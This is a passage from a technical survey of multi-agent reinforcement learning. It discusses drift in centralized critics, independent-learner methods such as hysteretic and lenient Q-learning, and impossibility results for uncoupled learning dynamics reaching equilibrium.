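where A is the advantage and ρ is the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one. The clip function cuts ρ off at 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the actor gains nothing by raising a good action's probability, or lowering a bad one's, beyond that range. If every ratio stayed within the range, one update could change a partner's behaviour by at most ε/2 on Malenfant's measure D, or 0.1 for ε = 0.2. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so the actual change can be larger, and the changes of several partners can add up.

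MADDPG and COMA are now mainly of historical interest. Amato wrote at the end of 2024 that neither was widely used any more, although many newer methods had adopted the centralized critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes CTDE as the dominant paradigm for cooperative problems. Recent work mostly varies what the critic receives and how the algorithm trains it:

- *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) combines a centralized critic with value factorization. It trains the critic on replayed episodes but draws the next joint action in the target from the current policies.
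- *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) covers teams in which the algorithm controls only some of the agents. In a coordination game, learners reached near-optimal policies markedly faster when their critic also received the histories of the teammates they didn't control.
- In *G2MAF* (2026), the critic stays in use after training. The algorithm trains it once on logged behaviour and then freezes it. When the agents act, the critic's gradient adjusts all their proposed actions together.

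G2MAF's critic avoids drift because it evaluates behaviour recorded in a fixed log. However, acting requires everyone's observations and proposed actions in one place. With the other methods, each agent acts alone after deployment, but agents that keep learning without the central information become independent learners again.

### The drift that remains in the critic

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, centralized training "resolves non-stationarity during training". The identity supports a weaker claim, because it covers only a single step. A critic estimates the whole return, which also depends on what happens afterwards. For a learner with policy π and a partner with policy μ, the value of a joint action (a, b) is

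Q(s, a, b) = R(s, a, b) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) Σ π(a′ | s′) μ(b′ | s′) Q(s′, a′, b′)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over next joint actions. R and T are fixed, as Lowe and colleagues argue, but the formula still contains the partner's policy μ.

For an example, let the matching game be the next state. The current step gives no reward, every joint action leads to the matching game, and the episode ends there. With a discount of 0.9, the critic's target for any joint action in the current state is 0.9 times the probability that the agents will match:

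| Partner's probability of A | Target if the learner keeps playing A | Target if the learner plays its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

When the partner's policy changes, the target for the same state and joint action falls from 0.72 to 0.27, even though the learner's own policy hasn't changed. A critic with a step size of 0.1 would need 21 updates of that entry to come within 0.05 of the new target. An independent learner is worse off because its estimates for the matching game also go out of date. The centralized critic's values for that game remain 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, so the new target is correct as soon as the algorithm draws next actions from the partner's new policy.

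Recent theoretical work tries to control this remaining drift. The proofs in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first freeze all the policies so that the critic has a fixed point to converge to, then show that a small change in the policies changes the critic's targets only proportionately. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) bounds the error of a critic that follows a moving target. One term in the bound is α²/β, where α is the actor's step size and β is the critic's. With both at 0.1, the term is 0.1, and lowering α to 0.01 reduces it to 0.001. A slower actor therefore lets the critic follow its target more closely, but it also takes longer to learn.

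Ordinary actor-critic methods have the same problem, since even a single agent's critic evaluates a policy that keeps changing. This comparison is a good defense of centralized training when all agents share a reward, because each actor's update then aims to raise the same return, and the team resembles a single learner with several parts. Amato reports that the basic centralized-critic algorithm converges to a local optimum in this setting, given suitable assumptions about exploration, step sizes and the networks. That optimum may be as poor as (b, b) in the climbing game.

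The reply fails when agents' rewards conflict, since an update that raises the partner's return can lower the learner's. Lowe and colleagues acknowledged that changing policies remained a problem, especially in competitive games, where an agent can overfit to its current opponents. They therefore also trained each agent as an ensemble of two or three policies and picked one at random for each episode, so opponents had to cope with all of them. In head-to-head tests, the ensembles beat agents with a single policy.

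### Three consequences of drift

Garrido-Merchán separates three consequences of learning alongside other learners. First, the fixed point of an agent's value updates moves, so its estimates need not converge even with unlimited data. Second, its replay buffer holds experience from old joint policies, and correcting for this means accounting for the other agents' policies as well as its own. Third, its value estimates average over partners' changing behaviour, so they don't describe any fixed game. He argues that a centralized critic fixes only the third, because the critic is stationary only for a fixed joint policy, and the joint policy is still changing.

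He is right that the fixed point moves, as the fall from 0.72 to 0.27 shows, and largely right about the averaging. MADDPG's critic does not average over the partners' present actions, and it values later steps under a single set of policies, the copied actors.

A centralized critic can solve much of the problem of outdated replay data, but how much depends on the algorithm. A stored step that includes all agents' actions remains a valid sample of R and T, and MADDPG's critic draws the next actions from copies of the actors that track the current policies. Its one-step target therefore needs no correction for the partners' old policies. A target that spans several stored steps does need one, because the old policies chose the later actions. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* weights old samples by how likely the current policies are to choose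 the same actions, with the weights capped at 1. Old data also affects which states the critic learns most about, and the partners' stored actions mislead MADDPG's actors.

Rock-paper-scissors shows that even a critic without any of these problems may not be enough. The game lasts one step, so the value doesn't depend on later actions, and a centralized critic can learn the payoff table once and never change it. But the best reply still depends on the opponent's current policy. Garrido-Merchán's two multiplicative-weights learners already had the payoff each action would have earned against the opponent, which is the information such a critic provides, and they still moved steadily away from the equilibrium.

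## Methods that keep the learners independent

A centralized critic needs a training phase in which one program records every agent's actions, and many real systems never have such a phase. In *I2Q* (2022), Jiang and Lu give the example of autonomous vehicles or robots that belong to different companies and have no access to one another's actions. Matignon and colleagues point out that robots in a team perceive their teammates through sensors and often can't tell which actions those teammates have taken. In *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning* (2024), Su, Zhou and colleagues also rule out parameter sharing, a common shortcut in which all agents train the same network, because some central party must hold the parameters.

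Independent learning also scales well. Matignon and colleagues trained 270 independent learners, one for each actuator of a simulated surface that pushes an object to a goal. After 300 trials, plain independent Q-learning took about 20 steps to reach the goal, compared with about three for the best policy, and the learned behaviour was not stable. They think the task was manageable because at most 16 actuators affect the object at any moment.

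Some researchers argue that independent Q-learning fails because of particular features of its update, and that an agent can change those features using information it already has. Most of the resulting methods fix only one or two of the failures.

### Giving less weight to bad outcomes

In the climbing game, independent learners move away from the best action because a penalty of −30 lowers its average reward. But if all agents share a reward and keep learning, a partner will eventually stop making the mistakes that cause the penalties, so an early −30 is a poor predictor of the action's later value.

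Distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000, ignores penalties altogether:

Q(s, a) ← max { Q(s, a), r + γ · maxᵦ Q(s′, b) }

The table starts at the lowest possible values, and each entry can only rise. In the climbing game, the estimates for a, b and c end at 11, 7 and 5 for the row player and at 11, 7 and 6 for the column player, so both agents choose a. Each estimate ends at the action's value when the partners respond as well as possible. This value doesn't depend on the partners' current policies, so their learning can't shift it, provided they keep trying all their actions. To avoid mixing up two equally good joint actions, an agent changes its policy only when its current choice no longer has the highest estimate.

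Lauer and Riedmiller proved that distributed Q-learning finds an optimal joint policy in cooperative games without randomness. It fails when rewards are noisy. In a partly random version of the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 7. Once a distributed Q-learner receives the 14, it never lowers its estimate for b, which stays higher than its estimate for a.

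Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed in 2007, reduces the effect of penalties without ignoring them. It has one step size for good news and a smaller one for bad news:

δ = r + γ · maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q(s, a) + βδ if δ < 0, with β < α

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.01, and the row player's estimate for a is 0. It plays a, the column player plays b, and both receive −30. The hysteretic estimate falls to 0 − 0.01 × 30 = −0.3, while a plain Q-learner's would fall to −3. If both players then play a, the reward of 11 raises the hysteretic estimate to −0.3 + 0.1 × 11.3 = 0.83, but the plain estimate only to −1.6.

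Against a partner that keeps choosing at random, each hysteretic estimate settles near the point where the rises and falls cancel on average:

| Action | Plain, row player | Hysteretic, row player | Plain, column player | Hysteretic, column player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.3 | 6.7 | −6.3 | 6.7 |
| b | −5.7 | 4.8 | −7.7 | 3.3 |
| c | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

Both hysteretic learners now prefer a. The column player does so only if the ratio of the step sizes, α/β, is greater than seven, and this threshold changes with the amount of exploration. Matignon and colleagues warn that the more the partners explore, the more optimistic the learner has to be. In a noisy penalty game, their hysteretic learners found a best joint action in 98% of trials with three agents, 14% with four and 56% with five.

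Lenient learning varies the optimism over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, reason that low rewards carry little information while the partners still act at random, and more once the partners have settled. Each action a has a temperature T(a), which falls a little every time the agent chooses it. In the version by Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, the learner always uses a result that is at least as high as its current estimate. It uses a lower one with probability

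1 − e^(−1/(θT(a)))

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. The temperature starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% with each choice of the action. With θ = 1, the learner uses about 2% of low rewards at first, 63% after 780 choices of the action and 95% after 1,000.

Panait and colleagues show how this helps when every payoff in the climbing game is random. The estimates for b first rise towards 14, so both agents play b often and its temperature falls. Payoffs of zero then begin to lower the estimates for b, and the agents try other actions. Action a still has a high temperature, so its penalties have little effect and its high rewards raise its estimate.

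The table gives the share of runs that ended at the best joint action. The lenient results come from Panait and colleagues and the others from Matignon and colleagues. The two groups used different run lengths and tuning, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Climbing game | One random payoff | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain independent Q-learning | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
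| Distributed | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Lenient | 99% | 99.9% | 94% |

Recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) keeps both an average and an optimistic value estimate for each action. It mixes them according to how often the action has produced its best reward, so an action whose best reward is rare gets a value close to its average. The method works only in games with a single state.

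Lenient learning's main drawback is tuning. Matignon and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they found the parameters too hard to set. Wei and Luke consider their version easy to tune, since it usually needs only θ. But their best value of θ was 10 million for the ordinary climbing game and 10 for the version in which all payoffs are random, so choosing θ well requires knowing how noisy the rewards are. Su and colleagues are more sceptical of the approach. They call hysteretic and lenient Q-learning heuristic and cite work in which both did worse than plain independent Q-learning.

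All these methods also assume a shared reward. In rock-paper-scissors, the best possible outcome of every action is a win, so an optimistic learner can't tell the actions apart.

### Learning from an idealized world

I2Q, short for ideal independent Q-learning, aims at the same quantity as distributed Q-learning, which is the value of an action if the partners respond as well as possible. It changes the transition probabilities that the agent learns from. Plain independent Q-learning estimates values in the induced MDP, where the partners' current policies determine the next state. Jiang and Lu replace those policies with the partners' best responses to the agent's own action:

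Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ), where a*₋ᵢ maximizes Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here Q is the optimal value of the joint action. The resulting transition probabilities don't change as the partners learn. Jiang and Lu prove that agents that run Q-learning on these probabilities converge to the optimal joint policy if there is only one.

An independent learner doesn't know Q or the partners' actions, so I2Q works with states instead. Each agent learns the value of moving from one state to the next:

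Qˢˢ(s, s′) = r + γ · max Qˢˢ(s′, s″)

The maximum in the Qˢˢ update runs over the states s″ that can follow s′. Qˢˢ doesn't depend on actions, so old experience stays valid whatever policies produced it. For each of its own actions, the agent picks the next state with the highest Qˢˢ among those that have followed that action, then updates its ordinary Q-values as if the action led there. A neural network learns to predict this best next state, with a penalty for predicting states far from those in the replay buffer.

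Suppose that each joint action in the climbing game leads to a different final state. Action a can then lead to outcomes worth 11, −30 or 0, and the row player's network predicts the one worth 11. This works only because the next state identifies the joint action. If several joint actions led to the same state with different rewards, Qˢˢ could not tell them apart.

The other main assumption is a deterministic environment. In a random one, the best next state may be the result of luck, the same error that misleads distributed Q-learning. Jiang and Lu bound the resulting error by

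(Δr / (1 − γ)) · (1 − p) / (1 − γp)

where Δr is the gap between the highest and lowest reward and p is the probability of the predicted next state, taken for the state and action where the bound is largest. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the bound is about 3.4Δr, more than a third of the widest possible gap between two returns. They argue that the penalty for unusual predictions keeps p from getting very small, and they report good results in random environments too.

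If there are several optimal joint policies, the agents can add the same small random bonus to their rewards, so that one policy earns slightly more than the others. They must agree on the bonus in advance, which is a mild form of the coordination that independent learning is meant to avoid.

### Correcting or discarding old experience

A replay buffer mixes results from partners' old policies with results from their current ones. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested two corrections on independent Q-learners.

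The importance-sampling correction weights each stored step by the probability that the partners would take their stored actions now, divided by the probability when the step happened. In the matching game, the partner's probability of playing A fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Stored steps in which it played A get a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and those in which it played B get 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Under the partner's old policy, the learner's action A earned a reward of 1 in 80% of steps and 0 in the rest, so its weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, which is the correct new value and requires no fresh data.

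However, the weights vary more widely as exploration falls. If the partner used to play A in 97.5% of rounds and now plays B in 97.5%, most stored steps get a weight of 0.026 and a few get 39. A buffer of 10,000 steps then estimates an average about as accurately as 260 fresh steps would. In the 2017 tests with feed-forward networks, reweighting did only slightly better than an uncorrected buffer. Computing the weights also requires the partners' action probabilities both when the step was stored and now, so the agents are no longer fully independent during training.

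The "fingerprint" correction adds a label to each agent's input showing how far training had progressed at that step. Jiang and Lu describe the label as the training iteration number and the exploration rate. The network can then learn that the same observation had a low value early in training and a higher one later, while still using all the data. Combining fingerprints with importance weights gave no extra benefit. Fingerprints require no access to the partners' policies, but they work only if the label is a good indicator of those policies. The current label is also always newer than any in the buffer, so the network has to extrapolate slightly.

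*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes simpler options, such as keeping only recent steps in the replay buffer or not using a buffer. It also describes concurrent replay, in which all agents train on samples from the same periods of the same episodes, though each agent stores only its own actions.

An agent could also try to detect when its experience has gone out of date. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector that needs only each episode's return. It averages the last eight returns, measures how strongly this average has been moving, and runs a statistical test of whether the latest ten measurements differ from earlier ones. They tested it on a speaker and a listener, changing either the reward or the colours of the landmarks after 20,000 episodes.

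| Detector, after the reward change | Average delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 251 | 10.7 |
| Without the measure of movement | 104 | 298.3 |
| Raw returns only | Detected in one run of three | 0 |

An independent learner could avoid much of the 6,000-step wait in the earlier buffer example by emptying its buffer after each alarm. But the full method gave a false alarm about once every 1,900 episodes, so a buffer of 10,000 one-step episodes would rarely fill before being emptied. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva did not test any such response, and they used only three runs per scenario. Their agents trained with MADDPG, which has centralized critics, and the change came from the task instead of the partners. A partner that learns gradually may never produce a clear change point. In rock-paper-scissors, the average return stays flat while the policies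 circle, so it gives a detector based on returns little evidence of change.

### Taking turns and learning at different speeds

Multi-agent alternate Q-learning (MA2QL) removes drift by letting only one agent learn at a time. In independent Q-learning, all agents interact with the environment and then all update. In MA2QL, all agents interact and one updates, then all interact again and the next one updates. Turning independent Q-learning into MA2QL takes swapping two lines of code.

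Su and colleagues prove that learning in turns converges to a Nash equilibrium in cooperative games, under certain conditions. While the other agents stay fixed, the learner faces a stationary MDP, and because the reward is shared, any improvement in its own return also improves the team's. The return therefore rises from turn to turn until no agent can improve it alone. The proof requires Q-tables, a single best action for each agent in each state, and a nearly exact solution in every turn. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, their formula gives 73 sweeps through the table to get within 0.1 of the exact values.

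In practice, far fewer sweeps per turn can be enough. Su and colleagues found that one was enough in a random game with 30 states and three agents with five actions each. When the agents learned from samples, MA2QL came close to the best possible return in under 100 steps, while independent Q-learning took about 2,000 steps and settled at a lower return. Both methods used the same number of samples and updates.

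MA2QL also did better on larger tasks with neural networks, although these results come from five runs per setting and are mostly learning curves. In two of three navigation tasks, independent Q-learning was ahead early in training, but MA2QL overtook it. MA2QL had a clear advantage when several agents each controlled some joints of a simulated robot. In StarCraft, both methods won every battle on the easy map, and MA2QL did better on the two harder ones. Here the agents kept old experience in their buffers, so the convergence proof doesn't apply.

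MA2QL requires all agents to follow a shared schedule, which may be hard to arrange between companies. It also does not solve the shadowed equilibrium problem, because the theorem guarantees only convergence to a Nash equilibrium, and the poor outcome (b, b) in the climbing game is one.

The WoLF principle ("win or learn fast"), from Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso, adjusts the learning speed without a preset schedule. Their algorithm, WoLF-PHC, keeps a Q-table and a separate policy, and gradually raises the probability of the action with the highest Q-value. An agent counts as winning if its current policy has a higher expected value than the average of its past policies, and otherwise as losing. It changes its policy in smaller steps when winning than when losing (0.03 and 0.06 in several of the tests by Matignon and colleagues).

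In rock-paper-scissors, an agent using the WoLF ("win or learn fast") rule changes its policy slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing, which is meant to damp the cycling between policies. Bowling and Veloso found that it converged in tests on several competitive and mixed games. It does not help with shadowed equilibria, and Matignon and colleagues report a success rate of 0% in the climbing game. In a task where four predators surround a prey, it had the best average result, but in two of the five runs the predators had not captured the prey after 10,000 trials.

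Multi-timescale learning lets all agents learn at once but at different speeds, so that slow learners look almost fixed to fast ones. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva mention a 2023 method of this kind by Nekoei and colleagues for cooperative agents. In the matching game, if the partner's probability of playing A falls by 0.001 per round and the learner updates its estimate for A every round with a step size of 0.1, the estimate lags behind the true value by about 0.01. With a step size of 0.01, the lag is about 0.1. The lag depends on how fast the learner updates relative to its partner, which is why separating their speeds can help. However, someone has to assign the speeds, and the slow agents take longer to learn.

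### Small policy steps

Independent PPO gives every agent its own actor and critic, and the critic receives only that agent's observations. Su and colleagues note that the method has been remarkably effective in several cooperative tasks, even though it has no explicit defence against nonstationarity. One explanation is that PPO's clipped objective discourages large policy changes, so each agent's environment changes little between updates.

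A bound by Su and colleagues makes this more precise. For Q-learning with a replay buffer, they compare the target that the stored data gives with the target under the partners' current policies. The two differ by at most

((2 − γ) / (1 − γ)) · r_max · D

where r_max is the largest reward and D is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities) between the partners' current policies and their average policy in the buffer. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 11. If the partners' policies have moved by 0.5, the bound is 5.5 r_max, more than half of the largest possible return of 10 r_max. If they have moved by 0.1, it is 1.1 r_max.

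The bound was derived for Q-learning, so applying it to PPO is only an analogy, but the main point still applies. PPO trains only on recent data, so D reflects only the latest changes. Each partner that stays within a clipping range of 0.2 adds at most 0.1 to D, so nine partners could raise D to 0.9, where the bound is no longer useful. Larger teams may therefore need a smaller clipping range, which also slows each agent's own learning.

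Small policy updates keep each critic's estimates more accurate, but they don't change the direction in which the policies move. In the climbing game, clipping only slows the agents' shift towards action c, and in rock-paper-scissors the policies still circle the equilibrium.

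## What can and cannot be proved about independent learning

Smaller steps, taking turns and better use of old data all give an independent learner a more accurate picture of its environment. But the two learners in the rock-paper-scissors simulation circled the equilibrium even though their picture was already accurate. The general explanation from game theory is that, in many games, a player's equilibrium strategy depends on the other players' payoffs. A player that knows only its own payoffs can't work out that strategy, however closely it follows the others' behaviour.

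### The theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players that adjust their mixed strategies continuously. A mixed strategy gives the probability of each action. Write x for the list of all players' current strategies and uⁱ for player i's payoff function. A learning rule is uncoupled if it has the form

dxⁱ/dt = Fⁱ(x; uⁱ)

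so that player i's change may depend on everyone's strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of the others.

A player in this model sees the others' exact current strategies, with no noise or delay, and knows what each of its own actions would earn against them. It therefore always knows its current induced MDP exactly, whereas an independent Q-learner has far less information. The theorem also covers learning rules that move players towards worse payoffs.

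Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, for certain games, no uncoupled rule that meets the conditions below converges to equilibrium in every game with nearly the same payoffs. Excluding unusual games therefore doesn't help, because each rule fails in some game however small the allowed change in payoffs. The theorem assumes that every game in the family has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that F is a smooth function of the current strategies alone, with no randomness. It also assumes that small deviations from the equilibrium die away exponentially, which means that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a negative real part. The Jacobian is the matrix that shows how fast each player's update changes as each player's strategy changes.

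One of their examples has three players with two actions each, L and R. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns wᵢ, a number close to 1, if it plays L while its target plays R. It earns 1 if it plays R while its target plays L, and 0 if they match. If player 1 plays L with probability p₁, player 3 is indifferent between its actions when w₃(1 − p₁) = p₁, so in equilibrium p₁ = w₃ / (1 + w₃). Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends only on player 3's payoff. If w₃ is 1, player 1 should play L half the time, and if w₃ is 1.5, it should do so 60% of the time.

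The proof takes five steps:

1. Start from the game in which every w is 1, where the equilibrium is (½, ½, ½). Change only w₃, so that the equilibrium moves to (y, ½, ½) for some y near ½.
2. A rule that converges to equilibrium has to stand still there, so player 1's update is zero at (y, ½, ½) in the changed game.
3. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games. Under an uncoupled rule, its update at (y, ½, ½) is therefore zero in the original game too, for every y near ½. When players 2 and 3 play their equilibrium strategies, player 1 doesn't move, whatever it is playing itself.
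4. Player 1's update therefore doesn't react to p₁, which makes the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian zero. The same argument for the other players makes the whole diagonal zero.
5. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is zero here. If they all had negative real parts, the sum would be negative, so the equilibrium can't be stable in the required sense.

Gradient play is a simple uncoupled rule in which each player shifts probability towards whichever action currently has the higher payoff. In the game with every w equal to 1, the Jacobian has eigenvalues −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i. Because the complex pair has a positive real part, a small deviation usually spirals outward, doubling in size about every 1.4 units of time.

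The argument can break down at step 1, which changes one player's payoffs while leaving another's alone. This is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, where each player's payoff is the negative of the other's, and in a game where the players share a reward. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in several families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games (in which a single function tracks every player's incentives), and that membership of such a family amounts to information about the other players' payoffs. The players needn't know that they have this information, and a rule can converge on every game in the family yet fail on games outside it.

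Players who know everyone's strategies and their own payoffs can recognize an equilibrium, because each can check that it would not gain by changing its strategy. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that this knowledge is not enough to reach one.

### Adding memory and randomness

Later work relaxed the conditions one at a time. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) surveys this work before extending the impossibility result to quantum games. Hart and Mas-Colell themselves showed in 2006 that discrete-time rules that react only to the last round can't guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium (one without randomization), even if the players may act at random, but that rules with two rounds of memory can.

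Under a rule with two rounds of memory, a player repeats its action if the last two joint actions were identical and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once the players play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they all stay there. With only one round of memory, a player whose action was a best reply can't tell whether the others' actions were too.

This is closer to search than to learning. While everybody acts at random, the probability of hitting a given joint action twice in a row is 1/81 for two players with three actions each, and about one in 3.5 billion for ten such players. The rule also requires players to see one another's actions. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong mention two families of methods, regret testing and learning by trial and error, that achieve similar guarantees without this requirement. They also describe Yakov Babichenko's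 result that if players see only their own payoffs, no single rule leads to exact pure equilibria in almost all the games that have them, although approximate equilibria remain possible.

A separate line of work keeps the rules deterministic and continuous but gives each player extra internal state. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules higher-order. In a simple version, each player forecasts its payoffs using an auxiliary variable z, which follows the payoff p with a short delay, so the gap between p and z shows which way the payoff is moving. The player then responds to the payoff it expects k units of time ahead instead of the current one.

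If the forecast used the exact rate of change, an eigenvalue λ of ordinary gradient play would become λ / (1 − kλ). In the three-player game with k = 1, all three eigenvalues would then have a real part of −0.5, so the deviations would shrink. The rule is still uncoupled, since no player has learned anything about the others' payoffs. Step 3 of the proof does not apply to this rule, because player 1's update now depends on its internal state as well as on the current strategies.

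With k still at 1, the same rule fails if all payoffs are a quarter as large, because two eigenvalues then have a real part of about +0.08. Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any game with an isolated fully mixed equilibrium, in which every player uses all its actions, some higher-order gradient rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. But they also prove that every such rule fails to converge to the equilibrium of some game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. Their counterexample is a rescaled version of the mismatching game. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026), they extend the positive result to other learning rules and to players that see only the payoffs they receive. They also construct pairs of games for which no single higher-order rule can learn the fully mixed equilibria of both.

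So somebody has to choose the rule to suit the game, which requires the knowledge that the players lack. Reaching the mixed equilibrium of a two-action coordination game, such as the matching game, also requires a rule with an unstable internal state, which Toonsi and Shamma consider unsuitable for a model of learning. Missing this equilibrium does no harm in the matching game, because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 1 for either pure equilibrium.

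### Correlated equilibria as an easier target

Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomize independently. A coarse correlated equilibrium drops that requirement. It is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead of taking the action drawn for it. In the matching game, playing (A, A) half the time and (B, B) the other half is such an equilibrium.

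Uncoupled rules can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in any game with a single state. A player's regret is the gap between what it has earned and what the best fixed action would have earned. Multiplicative weights, with suitable step sizes, keeps the average regret per round close to zero against any opponents. If every player uses such a rule, the average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often credit this process with reaching a correlated equilibrium, a stricter notion in which a player can't gain by switching even after learning its assigned action.

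Hart and Mas-Colell remark that some coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule. The matching game is an example. If two learners alternate between (A, A) and (B, B), each one's average policy is to play A half the time. Two agents that follow these average policies independently match only half the time and get an average payoff of 0.5 instead of 1. To get the full payoff, they need a shared signal that indicates the next joint action.

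### Games with states

Stochastic games add a further difficulty, as in this two-state example. Agent 1 acts in state 1 and agent 2 acts in state 2. The acting agent can keep the game in the current state or move it to the other. The discount factor is 0.75.

| State and action | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, send | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, keep | 3 | 1 |
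| State 2, send | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 keeps, agent 1 prefers to send, because it then receives a reward of 3 at every step in state 2. If agent 1 sends, agent 2 does better by sending the game back and receiving 3 every other step. But once agent 2 sends, agent 1 prefers to keep, and then agent 2 also prefers to keep, which starts the cycle again. The only stationary equilibrium (one in which behaviour depends on the state alone) is mixed. Agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12. Each agent's two actions then both have a value of 4.

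If two of agent 2's rewards, for "state 1, keep" and "state 2, send", rise from 0 to 0.25, every Q-value of both agents in the equilibrium stays the same, but agent 1's equilibrium probability of sending falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman used games of this kind in 2005 to show that Q-values alone don't determine an equilibrium policy. An algorithm that learns every agent's Q-values perfectly and then derives the policies from them alone can't distinguish these two games, so the problem also affects centralized methods.

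Zinkevich and colleagues proposed cyclic equilibria as an alternative, in which the agents repeat a fixed sequence of policies. In the original two-state game, working backwards from a distant final step produces a five-step cycle. Both agents keep for two steps, then only agent 2 sends, then both send, then only agent 1 sends. Neither agent can gain by departing from this schedule. But the agents need a common clock, and an algorithm that waits for its values to settle would never find the cycle.

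Looking for a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium instead doesn't make the problem easier. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that finding one is PPAD-hard, even approximately and even with two players that take turns. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but most computer scientists expect no fast general algorithm for the hardest of them, which include finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. When players take turns, only one acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous choices to correlate, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is just a stationary Nash equilibrium.

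Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether the regret approach carries over to games with states. They wanted an efficient algorithm that all agents could run independently and that would give each of them low regret. The algorithm would only have to work against copies of itself, not against arbitrary opponents. They proved three negative results:

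- With two players restricted to policies that depend only on the current state and step, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless PPAD problems are easy.
- With three players and arbitrary policies, the same holds under a slightly stronger assumption, that randomized algorithms can't solve PPAD problems quickly either.
- If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of players. This result requires no assumption about computational complexity.

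All three hold even if a central program controls every agent, and the first two hold even if that program knows the whole game. The difficulty therefore can't come from nonstationarity or from a lack of communication during learning.

The hardness result for independent learning depends on the requirement that agents randomize independently within each episode. If agents that meet this requirement have low regret over, say, 1,000 episodes, then picking one of their 1,000 joint policies at random gives a coarse correlated equilibrium with a short description. Foster and colleagues show how to turn any two-player game with a single state into a stochastic game where an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game can be recovered from any such equilibrium.

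The proof uses a method for combining predictions. An agent that watches the play during an episode can predict its opponents almost as well as if it knew which of the 1,000 policies they were using. Not knowing adds at most ln 1,000, or about 7, to its total log loss, however long the episode is. The agent could then exploit any predictable play that is not close to equilibrium. Low regret means that such exploitation would gain little, so most of the play must already be close to a Nash equilibrium.

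These are worst-case results, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. The results also depend on how regret is defined. An earlier algorithm, from 2022, achieves low regret if it is measured only against policies that ignore the episode's history. Foster and colleagues consider that comparison too weak in general, because the best reply to changing opponents usually depends on what those opponents have done so far.

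### Where independent learners provably converge

Existing convergence results for independent learners apply only to restricted classes of games, guarantee only a weaker solution, or show convergence of something other than the current policies, such as their average. A rock-paper-scissors player that cycles evenly through pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors plays the equilibrium strategy on average, but an opponent that knows its current policy can win every round. Convergence of the average is enough for computing an equilibrium if the average policy is stored and deployed. If a neural network keeps learning while in use, the latest policy itself must converge, which is called last-iterate convergence.

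Two-player zero-sum stochastic games have the most complete theory. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, describe a decentralized Q-learning rule for agents that don't see their opponent's actions and may not even know that they have an opponent. Each agent chooses actions with probabilities π given by Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature, and makes two updates:

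q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α / π(a | s)) [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]

v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) − v(s) ]

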